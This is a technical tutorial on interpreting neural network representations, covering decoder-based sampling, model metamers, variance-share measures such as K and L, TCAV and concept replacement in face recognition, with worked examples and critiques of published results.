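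Another experiment tested the hypothesis, from Geirhos and colleagues in 2018, that image classifiers rely on texture more than shape. Rombach and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with one trained on Stylized ImageNet, where style transfer replaces the original textures. They gave both networks patches of pure texture and generated samples from the penultimate layer. For the ordinary network, the samples showed recognisable objects of the texture's class. When they gave that network stylised photographs, which keep the shape but not the texture, the samples were unrecognisable. The network trained on stylised images recognised objects by shape, and the samples generated from its representations of sketches were realistic pictures.

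BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, was the decoder in this experiment and also produced the training images for t. It generates whole objects even if z contains no information about shape. So if a patch of fur leads to a picture of a whole bear, this means the patch and the whole animal have similar representations, not that the layer has inferred the bear's shape.

Because the method calculates v explicitly, one can also hold v fixed and change z. Rombach and colleagues altered a photograph of a Siamese cat almost imperceptibly so that ResNet-101 classified it as a mountain lion. They combined v from the original photograph with z from the altered one and decoded the result at several layers. The altered representation moved gradually towards the mountain lion from layer to layer.

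### Sampling with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in noisy images. It then generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Bordes and colleagues built a version, RCDM, that receives z at every step, which guides it toward images with that representation. Starting from different noise gives another image for the same z. RCDM needs neither an autoencoder nor an invertible network, but each type of representation needs its own diffusion model, and the method has no separately trained v that one could hold fixed while changing z.

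Bordes and colleagues applied RCDM to self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. During training, such a model receives altered versions of the same photograph, such as crops or copies with different colours, and learns to give them similar outputs. The model's backbone, here a ResNet-50, produces 2,048 numbers, which a smaller network called the projector processes further. The training objective, which might be expected to make the model discard colour, applies only to the projector's output. After training, people usually throw the projector away and use the backbone.

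Samples from the backbones reproduced the scale of the object, the background colours and whether the photograph was in greyscale. So the backbones had kept information about several alterations that training was supposed to make them ignore, though they seemed insensitive to vertical shifts. Samples from the projectors varied much more and generally no longer depended on greyscale or background colour.

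There were exceptions among the self-supervised models. DINO's projector still encoded scale, and SimCLR's projector kept some information about the background. In Barlow Twins, the backbone and the projector differed little, except that the projector was less sensitive to colour changes. Linear probes support the general pattern. In four self-supervised models, they predicted the ImageNet class 8 to 10 percentage points more accurately from the backbone than from the projector. One therefore has to know both what a model was trained to ignore and which layer the training objective acted on.

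Samples can also explain why a model fails. Bordes and colleagues trained VICReg, a self-supervised model, with cropping as the only alteration to the images. A linear probe on it was 95% accurate on training images but only about 20% on new ones. Samples from the representation of a guitar had the right colours but nothing of the guitar's shape. A probe for "guitar" would have scored low without showing why. They also sampled from VICReg during normal training. After one pass through the data, samples from the representation of a parrot showed vehicles in similar colours, and after five passes the shapes were better defined.

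*FeatInv* (2025) uses a newer diffusion model, covers more recent architectures, and applies the idea to feature maps instead of a single vector. Feature maps preserve positions in the image.

### Checking the samples

A sample is useful only if it has the representation z. To check, one runs the generated image through the network and compares the result with z. For each sample, Bordes and colleagues ranked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set by how close their representations were to the sample's, and recorded the rank of the image that had supplied z. A rank of 1 means that no other image was closer.

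| Model | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| DINO | 1.00 |
| Barlow Twins | 1.00 |
| SwAV | 1.01 |
| SimCLR | 1.16 |
| Supervised | 5.65 |

The supervised model's higher rank doesn't necessarily mean worse samples. Bordes and colleagues point out that supervised training moves images of the same class close together, so a tiny error can change which one is nearest. A rank of 1 also doesn't guarantee a precise match if the images are far apart. It's better to report the distance itself too, along with the distances between unrelated images and between slightly altered copies of one image.

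This check can detect a generator whose samples vary too much. IC-GAN, a related model, is trained to generate up to 50 of an image's nearest neighbours in representation space as well as the image itself. Its samples were more varied than RCDM's, but their representations were also farther from z, so some of the variation came from differences that z does encode.

Re-encoding can't detect a generator with too little variety, because ten identical images with the right z would all pass. To test for this with the invertible network, one can calculate v = t(E(x) | Φ(x)) for real images not used in training and check whether the values follow a standard normal distribution. In the brightness example, suppose the true standard deviation for a given z is 0.5 but t has learned 0.25. The values of v for real images then have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, which shows that the generated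 images vary only half as much as they should.

The next step is to compare these samples with samples that don't depend on z, because a property that stays constant across the samples for one z is only evidence if it varies when z does. Suppose that 5% of the faces in a data set wear glasses. If 245 out of 250 samples for one z show glasses, z almost certainly encodes glasses or something closely tied to them. If 238 out of 250 samples for another z show no glasses, that isn't evidence that z encodes whether a face has them, because random faces would give the same result.

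One can turn such a comparison into a measure of information, as Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, did to study when diffusion models generate different properties of an image. They compared how well a model removes noise with and without knowledge of a feature Y. If m(γ) is the smallest possible squared error at signal-to-noise ratio γ, and m_Y(γ) is the smallest possible error when Y is known, then

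dI(Y; X_γ)/dγ = ½[m(γ) − m_Y(γ)],

where X_γ is the noisy image. Adding up the right-hand side over all noise levels gives the information that the image contains about Y. In practice the estimate is unreliable when there is very little noise. Pan and colleagues used it for class labels, object outlines and edges, and did not apply it to the hidden layers of a classifier.

Sampling needs an untrained baseline, as probing does. Rombach and colleagues found that an untrained SqueezeNet mostly preserved the background colour and, to a lesser degree, the digit's colour.

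### When the decoder or the data produce the constancy

A decoder may reconstruct an image poorly because of its training, even when the representation contains the necessary information. Bordes and colleagues gave DINO a segmentation mask from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose masks mark the road, the cars and so on in flat colours. An RCDM trained on ImageNet photographs could not reproduce the mask well. A second RCDM, trained on Cityscapes masks with DINO unchanged, reconstructed it almost exactly, so DINO had kept the layout in z.

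The second result also has to be read carefully, because all Cityscapes masks have flat colours and resemble street scenes. The new RCDM would have drawn these features even for an uninformative z, so only the details that differ between masks are evidence about DINO. The decoder's training data therefore has to include the kind of image under study, and the concept has to vary across those images.

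Correlated concepts cause the same problem here as with probes. Suppose that z encodes only the digit and that every 3 in the decoder's training data is red. All the samples for a 3 will be red, because a green 3 is unlikely under that data. The layer will seem to have kept the colour, even though repainting the 3 would leave z unchanged. Likewise, because CelebA lacks bearded women, a z that encodes only that a face is a woman's will give only beardless samples.

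Balancing the decoder's training data solves this for concepts one can control. For others, one can edit the image directly and check whether z changes.

The code between the encoder and the decoder is another possible cause. If its 128 numbers can't represent the pattern on a tie, the decoder will produce an arbitrary pattern or omit it, whatever z contains. One should first check that the autoencoder can reconstruct the property from an ordinary image. If it can't, the samples provide no evidence about whether z encodes that property.

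### Searching beyond natural images

Even a perfect decoder restricts the search, because natural sampling draws from

p(x | z) ∝ p(x) for images with Φ(x) = z.

An image that never occurs in the data has p(x) = 0, so it never appears among the samples, even if it has exactly the right representation.

Suppose two properties of an image, s and n, both indicate which digit it shows. In every natural image they agree, so a 3 has s = 3 and n = 3, and a classifier that uses only s labels every natural image correctly. Generating natural images with s = 3 doesn't reveal that the classifier discards n, because they all have n = 3 too. An image with s = 3 and n = 8 does reveal it, because it has the same representation as a natural 3, but a person who goes by n would call it an 8.

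In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that real classifiers behave like this. They built an image classifier that is an invertible neural network, so its final layer has as many numbers as the image. The classifier uses the first few, one score per class, to name the class and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, about the same as VGG19's (28.7%) and ResNet-18's (30.4%).

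They then combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of a second image and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. This worked for ImageNet photographs and handwritten digits. For a ResNet-152, which is not invertible, they searched for such images by gradient descent and found the same problem, though the scores matched only approximately.

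Jacobsen and colleagues call a network excessively invariant when its activations stay the same even though an image has changed so much that a person would assign it to another class. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a change people can't see alters the network's answer.

They trace the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy. It rewards class scores that predict the label, but once some features do this well, nothing encourages the network to use the others. In one variant of MNIST, the position of one extra pixel revealed each digit's class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images, but when the researchers removed the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of the test images, though the digits were still legible. In another variant, where each digit had its own background texture, randomising the textures raised the error to 87.8%.

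As a remedy, they trained a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers and trained the main network to make that prediction fail. This pushes information about the class into the scores. The invertible network's error on the images without the extra pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. Changing the ignored numbers altered a digit's style but no longer changed its identity.

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a model as a given image or sound. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at one layer matched the original's. They accepted a metamer only if the match was much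 better than between random pairs of training examples on three different measures, and the model assigned the metamer to the same class as the original.

Human participants sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks, participants were less accurate on metamers from deeper layers, and they were close to chance at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks recognised the metamers as easily as the originals. The results were the same for four self-supervised vision models and, with sounds, for two networks that recognise spoken words. These networks therefore treat many inputs as equivalent even though people perceive them as completely different.

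Some of the noise comes from the method. As the two-pixel example showed, gradient descent doesn't change the variation that z leaves out, so if the search starts from noise, that part of the image stays noisy. Feather and colleagues tried other optimisation strategies, but recognition remained poor. Requiring the images to be smooth improved recognition, but it was still far below the level for natural images. Still, the noise couldn't remain if the layer were sensitive to it.

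Adversarial training, which trains the network on images with small perturbations designed to mislead it, had a larger effect. It made metamers more recognisable for every vision model trained this way, while random perturbations of the same size didn't help. But metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images, and among 25 adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

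Training on Stylized ImageNet made no difference to recognition. This is compatible with the samples from Rombach and colleagues' ResNet-50, even though those did follow the object's shape after such training. Among natural-looking images, those with the same z had similar shapes, but outside that set, z could stay almost the same even when an image had no recognisable shape.

Other models usually failed to recognise the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so many of these invariances seem to be specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes them to the architecture and the training data, and studies metamers for several networks at once. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs. *MAME* uses feedback from human participants to guide the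 search.

A metamer only has to match the original's activations, so the search doesn't look for the most different image that would do so. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method that does, called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It works on one unit, for example the output neuron for "cup", and starts from a reference image that excites the unit strongly. It then searches for images that pursue two goals at once:

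- make the activations at an earlier layer, or the pixels, as different as possible from those of the reference image;
- keep the activation of the chosen unit as close as possible to its original value.

An evolutionary algorithm proposes codes of 4,096 numbers, and an image generator turns them into pictures. The algorithm has two goals and keeps the codes that can't be improved on one without getting worse on the other. The method needs only the activations, so in principle it would also work on neurons in a living brain.

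The type of variation depended on where Tausani and colleagues measured the difference. When they maximised the difference in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. For a middle layer, the changes were mostly in texture and colour, and for a deep layer they included the viewpoint and the number of objects. For 77 output neurons of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the images found by maximising pixel differences were farther from the reference than two typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. The neurons' activation fell by 34% on average, so they were only loosely invariant to these changes. The result also applies to neurons taken one at a time, and far more images share one neuron's activation than share a whole vector z.

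Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to classify such images. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from the standard one. Maximising the difference in deeper layers narrowed this gap, making the adversarially trained network's images harder to recognise and the standard network's easier. The generator had learned from natural images and steered the search towards them, so even this method doesn't explore all possible inputs.

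The choice between these methods depends on the claim. Natural samples are better than metamers for finding out which concepts z preserves in ordinary use, because they vary only in ways that the data allow. A metamer of a dog can look like noise, but it has the same z as the dog and the network still classifies it as one, so its appearance doesn't show that the layer has discarded "dog". Testing a claim that the network can't confuse two things requires a search that isn't limited to natural images. SqueezeNet's samples after 36,000 steps all showed the right digit, but there may still be an image that looks like an 8 to everyone and has the representation of a 3.

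## Calculating how much of each concept a representation captures

The images sampled from SqueezeNet's representations show that z came to encode the digit during training, but not how much of it z captures. To calculate this, Rombach and colleagues trained a second invertible neural network, e, which converts the autoencoder's code into separate groups of coordinates, one for each concept. They then measured how much of the variation in each group comes from z.

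### Sorting the code into concept factors

The 64 numbers in the autoencoder's code z̄ don't correspond to concepts, so the network e converts them into 64 others that are grouped by concept. The concept factors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are for digit class, foreground colour and background colour, and the residual factor e₀ is for everything else. The network is invertible, so it loses no information. Its blocks work like those of t, the network that recovers the left-out variation v, except that they don't take z as an input.

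Pairs of images define the concepts. The two images in a pair for e₁ show the same digit in different styles and colours. For e₂, they share a foreground colour but differ in digit and background, and for e₃, they share a background colour but differ in the colour of the digit.

Training pushes e towards a simple statistical model of these pairs. Within one image, all coordinates are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Between the two images, each coordinate of the shared factor has a correlation of ρ = 0.9, and every other coordinate has a correlation of zero. If e_k and e′_k are the values of coordinate k for the two images, the loss for a pair that shares concept i is

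ℓ = ½ [ Σ (k in factor i) (e′_k − ρe_k)² / (1 − ρ²) + Σ (other k) e′_k² + Σ (all k) e_k² ] − log |det ∇e(z̄)| − log |det ∇e(z̄′)| + constant.

As in the loss for t, the determinants prevent the network from shrinking every code to zero.

Suppose a coordinate equals 1 for both images. The second image's value adds ½ × 0.1²/0.19 ≈ 0.03 to the loss if the coordinate is in the shared factor, and 0.5 if it is outside. If the coordinate is instead 1 for one image and −1 for the other, the second value adds ½ × 1.9²/0.19 = 9.5 inside the factor and still 0.5 outside. The loss is therefore lowest when properties that the two images share are in the factor and those that differ are outside it.

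A correlation of exactly 1 would make the formula divide by zero. Esser and colleagues, who introduced this loss, chose 0.9 to allow for low-quality pairs. Their published code uses 0.975, which is much stricter, because the mismatched coordinate then adds about 39.5 instead of 9.5.

### Two shares of variance

Once t and e are trained, one can generate codes from any combination of z and v, and see which of the two makes the codes vary. The left-out share is the fraction of the code's variance that remains when z stays the same and only v changes:

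L = E_x′[ Var_v( t⁻¹(v | Φ(x′)) ) ] / Var_x,v( t⁻¹(v | Φ(x)) ).

The numerator is the variance over v for one image x′, averaged over many images. The denominator is the total variance when both the image and v change. Rombach and colleagues calculated L for several layers of ResNet-101. They report that L correlated strongly with the ability of an adversarial attack to push a layer's representation towards the wrong class.

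The explained share of a concept swaps the roles of z and v and uses a concept factor in place of the whole code. The calculation has five steps:

1. Draw one value v′ from the standard bell curve.
2. Combine v′ with the representation z of each validation image, run t backwards to get a code, and use e to convert the code into factors.
3. Calculate the variance of factor i across the images.
4. Repeat this with other values of v′ and take the average.
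5. Divide by the total variance of factor i when both the image and v change.

In symbols,

K_i = E_v′[ Var_x( e_i(t⁻¹(v′ | Φ(x))) ) ] / Var_x,v( e_i(t⁻¹(v | Φ(x))) ).

For a factor with several coordinates, the natural reading is to add their variances. K for background colour is 0% if the background factor stays the same whichever image z comes from, and 100% if it depends only on z.

### What the explained share measures

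K can differ greatly from R², the share of a concept's variance that is predictable from z. Rombach and colleagues don't discuss the difference, and the derivation below is not from their paper.

Take one coordinate e of a concept factor and split it into

e = μ + A(z) + B(v) + C(z, v).

Here μ is the overall average. A(z) is the difference between μ and the average of e for a given z, and B(v) is the same for a given v. C(z, v) is the interaction, which is whatever remains. Since z and v are independent, the variances of the three parts add up to the total, V_A + V_B + V_C = Var(e). Holding v fixed stops B from varying but not A or C, and holding z fixed stops A from varying but not B or C. Therefore

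K = (V_A + V_C) / Var(e),

L = (V_B + V_C) / Var(e),

R² = V_A / Var(e) = 1 − L,

where L is now the left-out share of this coordinate instead of the whole code. K is never smaller than R², and K and L add up to more than 100% whenever there is an interaction.

Let a be a number that depends only on z, and let b be a number that depends only on v. Both have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Coordinate | K | L | R² |
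|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.6a + 0.8b | 36% | 64% | 36% |
| e = a × b | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The sum has no interaction, so its shares are 0.6² and 0.8². The product consists entirely of interaction. If a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, e is an XOR of the two. Whatever a is, e is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so z contains no information about e. But if b stays the same, changing a always flips e, and K is 100%.

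The size of the interaction can also depend on which solution t learns in training. Suppose that background brightness follows a standard bell curve and is independent of z, that z contains the digit, and that a is +1 for odd digits and −1 for even ones. Then t could learn to generate brightness as v or as a × v. Both solutions give the right distribution of brightness for every z and have the same training loss, because flipping a sign changes neither the length of v nor any volume. Yet K is 0% if brightness is v and 100% if it is a × v. L is 100% in both cases, which gives the correct R² of 0.

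A low K is more informative than a high one because neither R² nor the interaction can exceed K. Anyone who reports a high K should also report 1 − L for the same factor, since computing it requires no further training.

### SqueezeNet during training

Rombach and colleagues trained a separate t for each of their 20 checkpoints. The autoencoder and e were the same throughout, so a change in K can't come from a change in how e sorts the code. They estimated each share from 10,000 samples and gave exact figures for two of the checkpoints:

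| Training step | Explained share of digit | Explained share of background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.57% | 38.44% |
| 36,000 | 36.08% | 2.76% |

Most of the change came between steps 10,000 and 15,000, when the network began to learn the task. The explained share of the digit rose closely with the network's accuracy. The figures for step 4,000 are still close to an untrained baseline because they come before this change.

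Because R² can't exceed K, z predicted at most 2.57% of the variance in the digit factor at step 4,000, and at most 2.76% of the variance in the background factor at step 36,000. The high share for background colour at step 4,000 shows that t and e can detect background colour in z when it is there, so the later low share is unlikely to be a fault of the method. These limits assume that t has learned the right distribution of codes at each checkpoint. A poorly trained t that ignored part of z would make K too low.

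The digit factor also contains variation within each digit class, which is why its figure is only 36.08% even though almost all the samples at step 36,000 showed the same digit as the original image.

Suppose there are only two digits, 3 and 8, and one coordinate is negative for every 3 and positive for every 8. Training pushes each coordinate towards a bell curve, so the 3s fill the lower half of the curve and the 8s fill the upper half. The average is about −0.8 for 3s and 0.8 for 8s, so digit class accounts for 64% of the variance. The other 36% is variation within each digit, for example in slant.

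If z contains only the digit class, R² for this coordinate is 64%, although the digit never changes between samples. K is about 66% if a larger v gives a larger value for both digits. If the factor also has a second coordinate that varies only within each class, K for the whole factor drops to about 33%, even though every sample still shows the right digit.

The digit factor has ten class averages, one for each digit, which can differ along at most nine directions. If the 64 coordinates were divided equally among the three concepts and the residual, the digit factor would have 16 of them. Digit class could then account for at most 9/16, or 56%, of the factor's variance.

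So 36.08% doesn't mean that z contains about a third of the information about which digit an image shows. Some of the 36.08% may come from handwriting style, which is partly in the same factor and which z may also retain. It is more informative to compare 36.08% with the share of the factor's variance that lies between digit classes than with 100%. That share is the R² a representation would get if it contained the exact class and nothing else, and one can calculate it directly from labelled images.

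Background colour has a similar ceiling. Three numbers specify a colour, so a factor with more than three independent coordinates must also vary in other ways. The figures of 38.44% and 36.08% therefore don't show that the early network encoded colour about as well as the later one encoded the digit.

### Counting coordinates instead

Esser and colleagues used a different measure. Their invertible network sorts z directly, without an autoencoder or v, and the user has to choose in advance how many coordinates each concept gets. They estimated this number from the pairs, reasoning that two images that share a concept should have correlated activations only if the layer encodes that concept.

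In the paper, the score of concept i is the sum of these correlations over all N coordinates of z,

s_i = Σⱼ corr(zⱼ, z′ⱼ),

and the residual gets the maximum score, N. The number of coordinates for concept i is then

N_i = N × exp(s_i) / Σ_k exp(s_k), rounded down.

One experiment compared an autoencoder with a digit classifier that was about 97% accurate, using a version of ColorMNIST with one random colour per image. Both representations had 64 coordinates.

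| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The classifier gives more coordinates to the digit and fewer to colour, as expected, but the paper's formula could produce these numbers only with implausibly high correlations. For colour to get 11 coordinates when the residual gets 31, exp(s − 64) has to equal 11/31, so s has to be about 62.96. Images that have the same colour but usually show different digits would then need an average correlation of 0.98, in a classifier that hardly responds to colour. Even with an average correlation of 0.9, colour would get no coordinates.

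The public code resolves the discrepancy. In it, Esser and colleagues add up the covariances of all the coordinates and divide by the total variance, so the score lies between −1 and 1, and the residual gets a score of 1 instead of 64. With scores of 0.7 for the digit and 0 for colour, this gives exactly the classifier's coordinate counts: 22 for the digit, 11 for colour and 31 for the residual. For the autoencoder, the instructions published with the code list 13 coordinates for the digit and 17 for colour, slightly different from the numbers in the paper.

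A concept with a score of zero still gets 11 coordinates, so the 11 coordinates for colour are not evidence that the classifier retains any information about colour. The number of coordinates each concept gets also depends on which other concepts are on the list. Adding another concept with a score of zero would reduce the digit's coordinates from 22 to 19, even if the classifier stayed the same.

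The score itself is more useful. If the two images in a pair share only the concept, the covariance of coordinate j between them equals Var(E[Zⱼ | C]), the variance across concept values of the coordinate's mean. The score in the code therefore estimates S, the share of the representation's variance explained by the concept. Calculated backwards from the numbers of coordinates, S is about 0.7 for the digit and close to 0 for colour in the classifier, and roughly 0.1 for the digit and 0.35 for colour in the autoencoder.

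K is a different quantity, the share of the concept factor's variance that comes from z.

### Variance is not importance

As the faint colour example showed, a network can depend on a concept that accounts for very little of the variance in z. The clearest evidence of this in trained networks comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. The researchers trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to output two independent properties of each list separately. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

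The network learned to classify both properties perfectly on new lists, and in both cases its last step was a linear classification of the penultimate layer. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only about 5%. The final layer can compensate with larger weights. A tenfold difference in variance is only about a 3.2-fold difference in standard deviation.

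The network used both signals. Shifting the activations along the direction for one property flipped the network's answer for that property on every test list without affecting the other answer. The hard property needed a smaller shift because its two values were closer together.

Several things besides use influenced how much variance a property got:

- Properties that the network learned earlier got more. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap, but the easy one still dominated.
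- Properties that a network can compute in several ways got less. There are different ways to combine inputs into an XOR, and each leaves a different pattern in the activations.
- Properties that were present in 10% of the training examples got less than equally difficult ones that were present in 50%.
- Properties with more possible values tended to get more. In a transformer trained on English sentences, which noun played a certain role accounted for much more variance near the output than whether that noun was singular or plural.

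The number of values a concept can take matters for the coloured digits, because digit class has ten. If the same network also had to predict whether a digit contains a closed loop, a yes-or-no question, the loop might account for less variance than digit class even if the network predicted both equally accurately.

The architecture also affects how much variance each concept accounts for. The researchers trained image classifiers to name an object's colour, texture and shape at once. At the final pooling layer, colour accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks. Shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip layers, although these networks also learned colour first. A higher S for shape in a ResNet is therefore not evidence that the ResNet relies on shape more than a plain network does.

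The bias towards easy properties is common but not universal. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout slightly favoured the hard property by the end of training. In images with three objects, where the networks also had to compare objects, the differences between properties had nearly disappeared by the penultimate layer.

With only the two main directions of its penultimate layer, the network trained on lists still got the easy property right every time but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to do better than chance on the hard property.

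Lampinen and colleagues argue that rescaling every direction to the same variance, which might avoid the problem, would introduce another large bias because many directions contain only noise. In the small network, the two outputs can depend on at most two directions of the penultimate layer, so equal scaling would give most of the weight to directions that don't affect them.

This objection applies fully to S and to the coordinate counts based on it, but less to K, because K divides by the variance of the concept factor instead of the variance of z. For the layer z = (digit, 0.01 × colour), S for colour is about 0.01%, but with a perfectly trained t, K would be the same as if the colour coordinate were 100 times larger. In practice, t may fail to learn from such a weak signal, just as a probe with limited weights can, and K would then be too low.

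### Which comparisons remain valid

The safest comparison is between one concept's explained shares at different stages of training, because the size of the factor, the number of values and the difficulty of the concept stay the same. In SqueezeNet, the digit's share became 14 times larger between steps 4,000 and 36,000, while background colour's share fell by 93%. Interactions between z and v could account for part of the digit's rise, but they can't hide a large amount of predictable colour at step 36,000, because K limits R².

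Comparing S over time is riskier. In the experiment with easy and hard properties, the variance of the easy property kept growing long after the network had mastered it, growing fastest while the network was improving on the hard one. So a rise in S doesn't necessarily mean the network has learned more about the concept or relies on it more.

One can also compare a concept's K between two layers or two networks if both use the same autoencoder and e. But each layer needs its own t, which may be harder to train on one layer than on another. Before interpreting a difference, one should check that the samples for both layers produce the right representations when fed back through the network.

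Values of 1 − L for different concepts in the same layer are not directly comparable, because the concepts' factors contain different amounts of unrelated variation. Dividing each value by the R² that the concept's labels alone would achieve puts them on a more similar scale. The scaled values still only compare how well z predicts the concepts, not how important the concepts are to the network.

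A very low K also needs care, because t could have missed a faint signal. For SqueezeNet at step 36,000, one could check this by training a probe to predict background colour from the same activations. If the probe did much better than the 2.76% suggests, the layer would have kept colour in a form that t missed.

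## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

A successful probe shows that z encodes a concept, but Ψ, the rest of the network, may not use it. To find out, one has to change the concept in z and see whether the output changes. The three common ways to do this are to move the activations slightly in the concept's direction, replace the concept's value with one from another input, or erase the concept from the representation.

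### Why presence does not imply use

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks encode properties that their task doesn't need. The networks read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

They built three versions of the training data, each with one grammatical property held constant: every main verb was in the past tense, every subject was singular, or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary examples. They then probed all the networks with sentences in which the property varied. The table gives the probes' accuracy for a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

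| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which another model had learned beforehand. When the networks started with random word vectors, accuracy for tense dropped to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same for both kinds of training data.

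When tense is held constant, training doesn't push a network to use it or to discard it. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where the irrelevant feature varied throughout training. The inputs were pairs of strings of the letters a and b, and the task was to decide whether both strings start with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe still detected c well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded c less well but did the task just as well, so spare capacity may be one reason why networks keep information that the task doesn't require.

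### Sensitivity: TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It starts with a linear probe for a concept, whose weights give a direction v of length 1. If h(z) is the score that the network gives to a class, such as "zebra", the sensitivity of that score to the concept is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = ∇h(z) · v.

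S(x) is the rate at which the model's score for a class rises as the activations for image x move towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose z has two coordinates, the direction for "striped" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the zebra score is

h(z) = 2 max(0, z₁) − z₂.

If z₁ is positive, the gradient is (2, −1) and S = 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. If z₁ is negative, the gradient is (0, −1) and S = −0.8. If four out of five zebra photographs have a positive z₁, the TCAV score is 80%.

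The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S. If the weight on z₁ were 1.34 instead of 2, the four positive sensitivities would shrink to 0.004, but the TCAV score would still be 80%. The average sensitivity would then be about −0.16, so a small step towards "striped" would on average lower the zebra score. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of S, and it makes sense to report the average sensitivity alongside the TCAV score.

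Any set of images, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe many times, typically 500, with a new set of random counterexamples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 50%. A meaningless direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so its scores should average 50%. In the example, reversing v turns a score of 80% into 20%. For the class "zebra", "striped" passed the test, but "dotted" failed in one layer despite a high score.

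With 500 runs, even a very small effect is significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. All the runs also use the same images of the concept, so a confound in those images affects every run, and the test does not detect it.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. For one network the caption was always correct, and for the others a random word replaced it in some of the images. The researchers measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a high score. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture increased as the captions became less reliable, and so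 did the picture's TCAV score. When 50 people used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's output, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

TCAV can also help to explain errors. A network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. For the grade "mild", TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that indicates more advanced disease.

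A derivative measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the zebra score rises from 0 to 1 as the amount of stripes s goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For an animal with s = 3 the derivative is zero, so TCAV doesn't count it, although removing the stripes would reduce the score to 0. The direction may also be wrong. For example, the "car" probe of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also responded to roads, so a high TCAV score for "car" could partly reflect the road.

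### Replacement: swapping one concept in a face

Larger changes are possible with the invertible network e, which sorts an autoencoder's code into concept factors. Rombach and colleagues used it on the face-recognition network FaceNet and photographs from CelebA:

1. Encode a photograph and convert the code into factors for hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smile, plus a residual.
2. Replace one factor with the same factor from a randomly chosen photograph that differs in this concept.
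3. Run e backwards and decode the result into an edited image x*.
4. Give both images to FaceNet and calculate the distance between its outputs, ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖.
5. Average the distance over the test set.

FaceNet reacted most to gender and glasses. Its reaction to gender isn't necessarily a fault, because a face whose apparent gender has changed usually looks like another person. Glasses don't change who someone is, so FaceNet should ignore them. They had also stayed visible in the images generated from its layers, so there is now evidence that FaceNet both encodes glasses and uses them.

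The ranking depends on the edits, and some of them changed more than the intended concept. Changing gender also changed hair length in all the examples in the paper's supplement, and making a face older gave it thin, white hair. Part of FaceNet's response to "gender" may therefore be a response to hair length. Rombach and colleagues regard such changes as a strength, because they follow the relationships between attributes in the data and produce coherent faces. They are a strength for image editing, but a test of whether FaceNet uses gender should separate it from hair length. One could repeat the test with StarGAN, an image editor that made very localised changes in their comparison, to see whether FaceNet still responds as strongly.

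Some edits changed the faces too little. The beard factor had no effect on women's faces, so averaging over all faces understates how much beards affect the model's output. If half the faces are women's and the edit moves the output by 0.8 for men and 0 for women, the average is 0.4. It would be better to report the distance only for faces where the edit visibly worked.

The distance also includes any error from the autoencoder, because x is an original photograph and x* is a decoded one. Decoding x without replacing anything would show how large this error is. Another control is to replace the glasses factor with one from a second person, where both people wear glasses or neither does. This changes the factor but not the concept. To judge whether a reaction matters in practice, one can compare it with the usual distance between two photographs of the same person.

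Because the edit changes the image, this method tests the whole network and doesn't identify which layer is responsible. To find the layer, one has to edit z itself.
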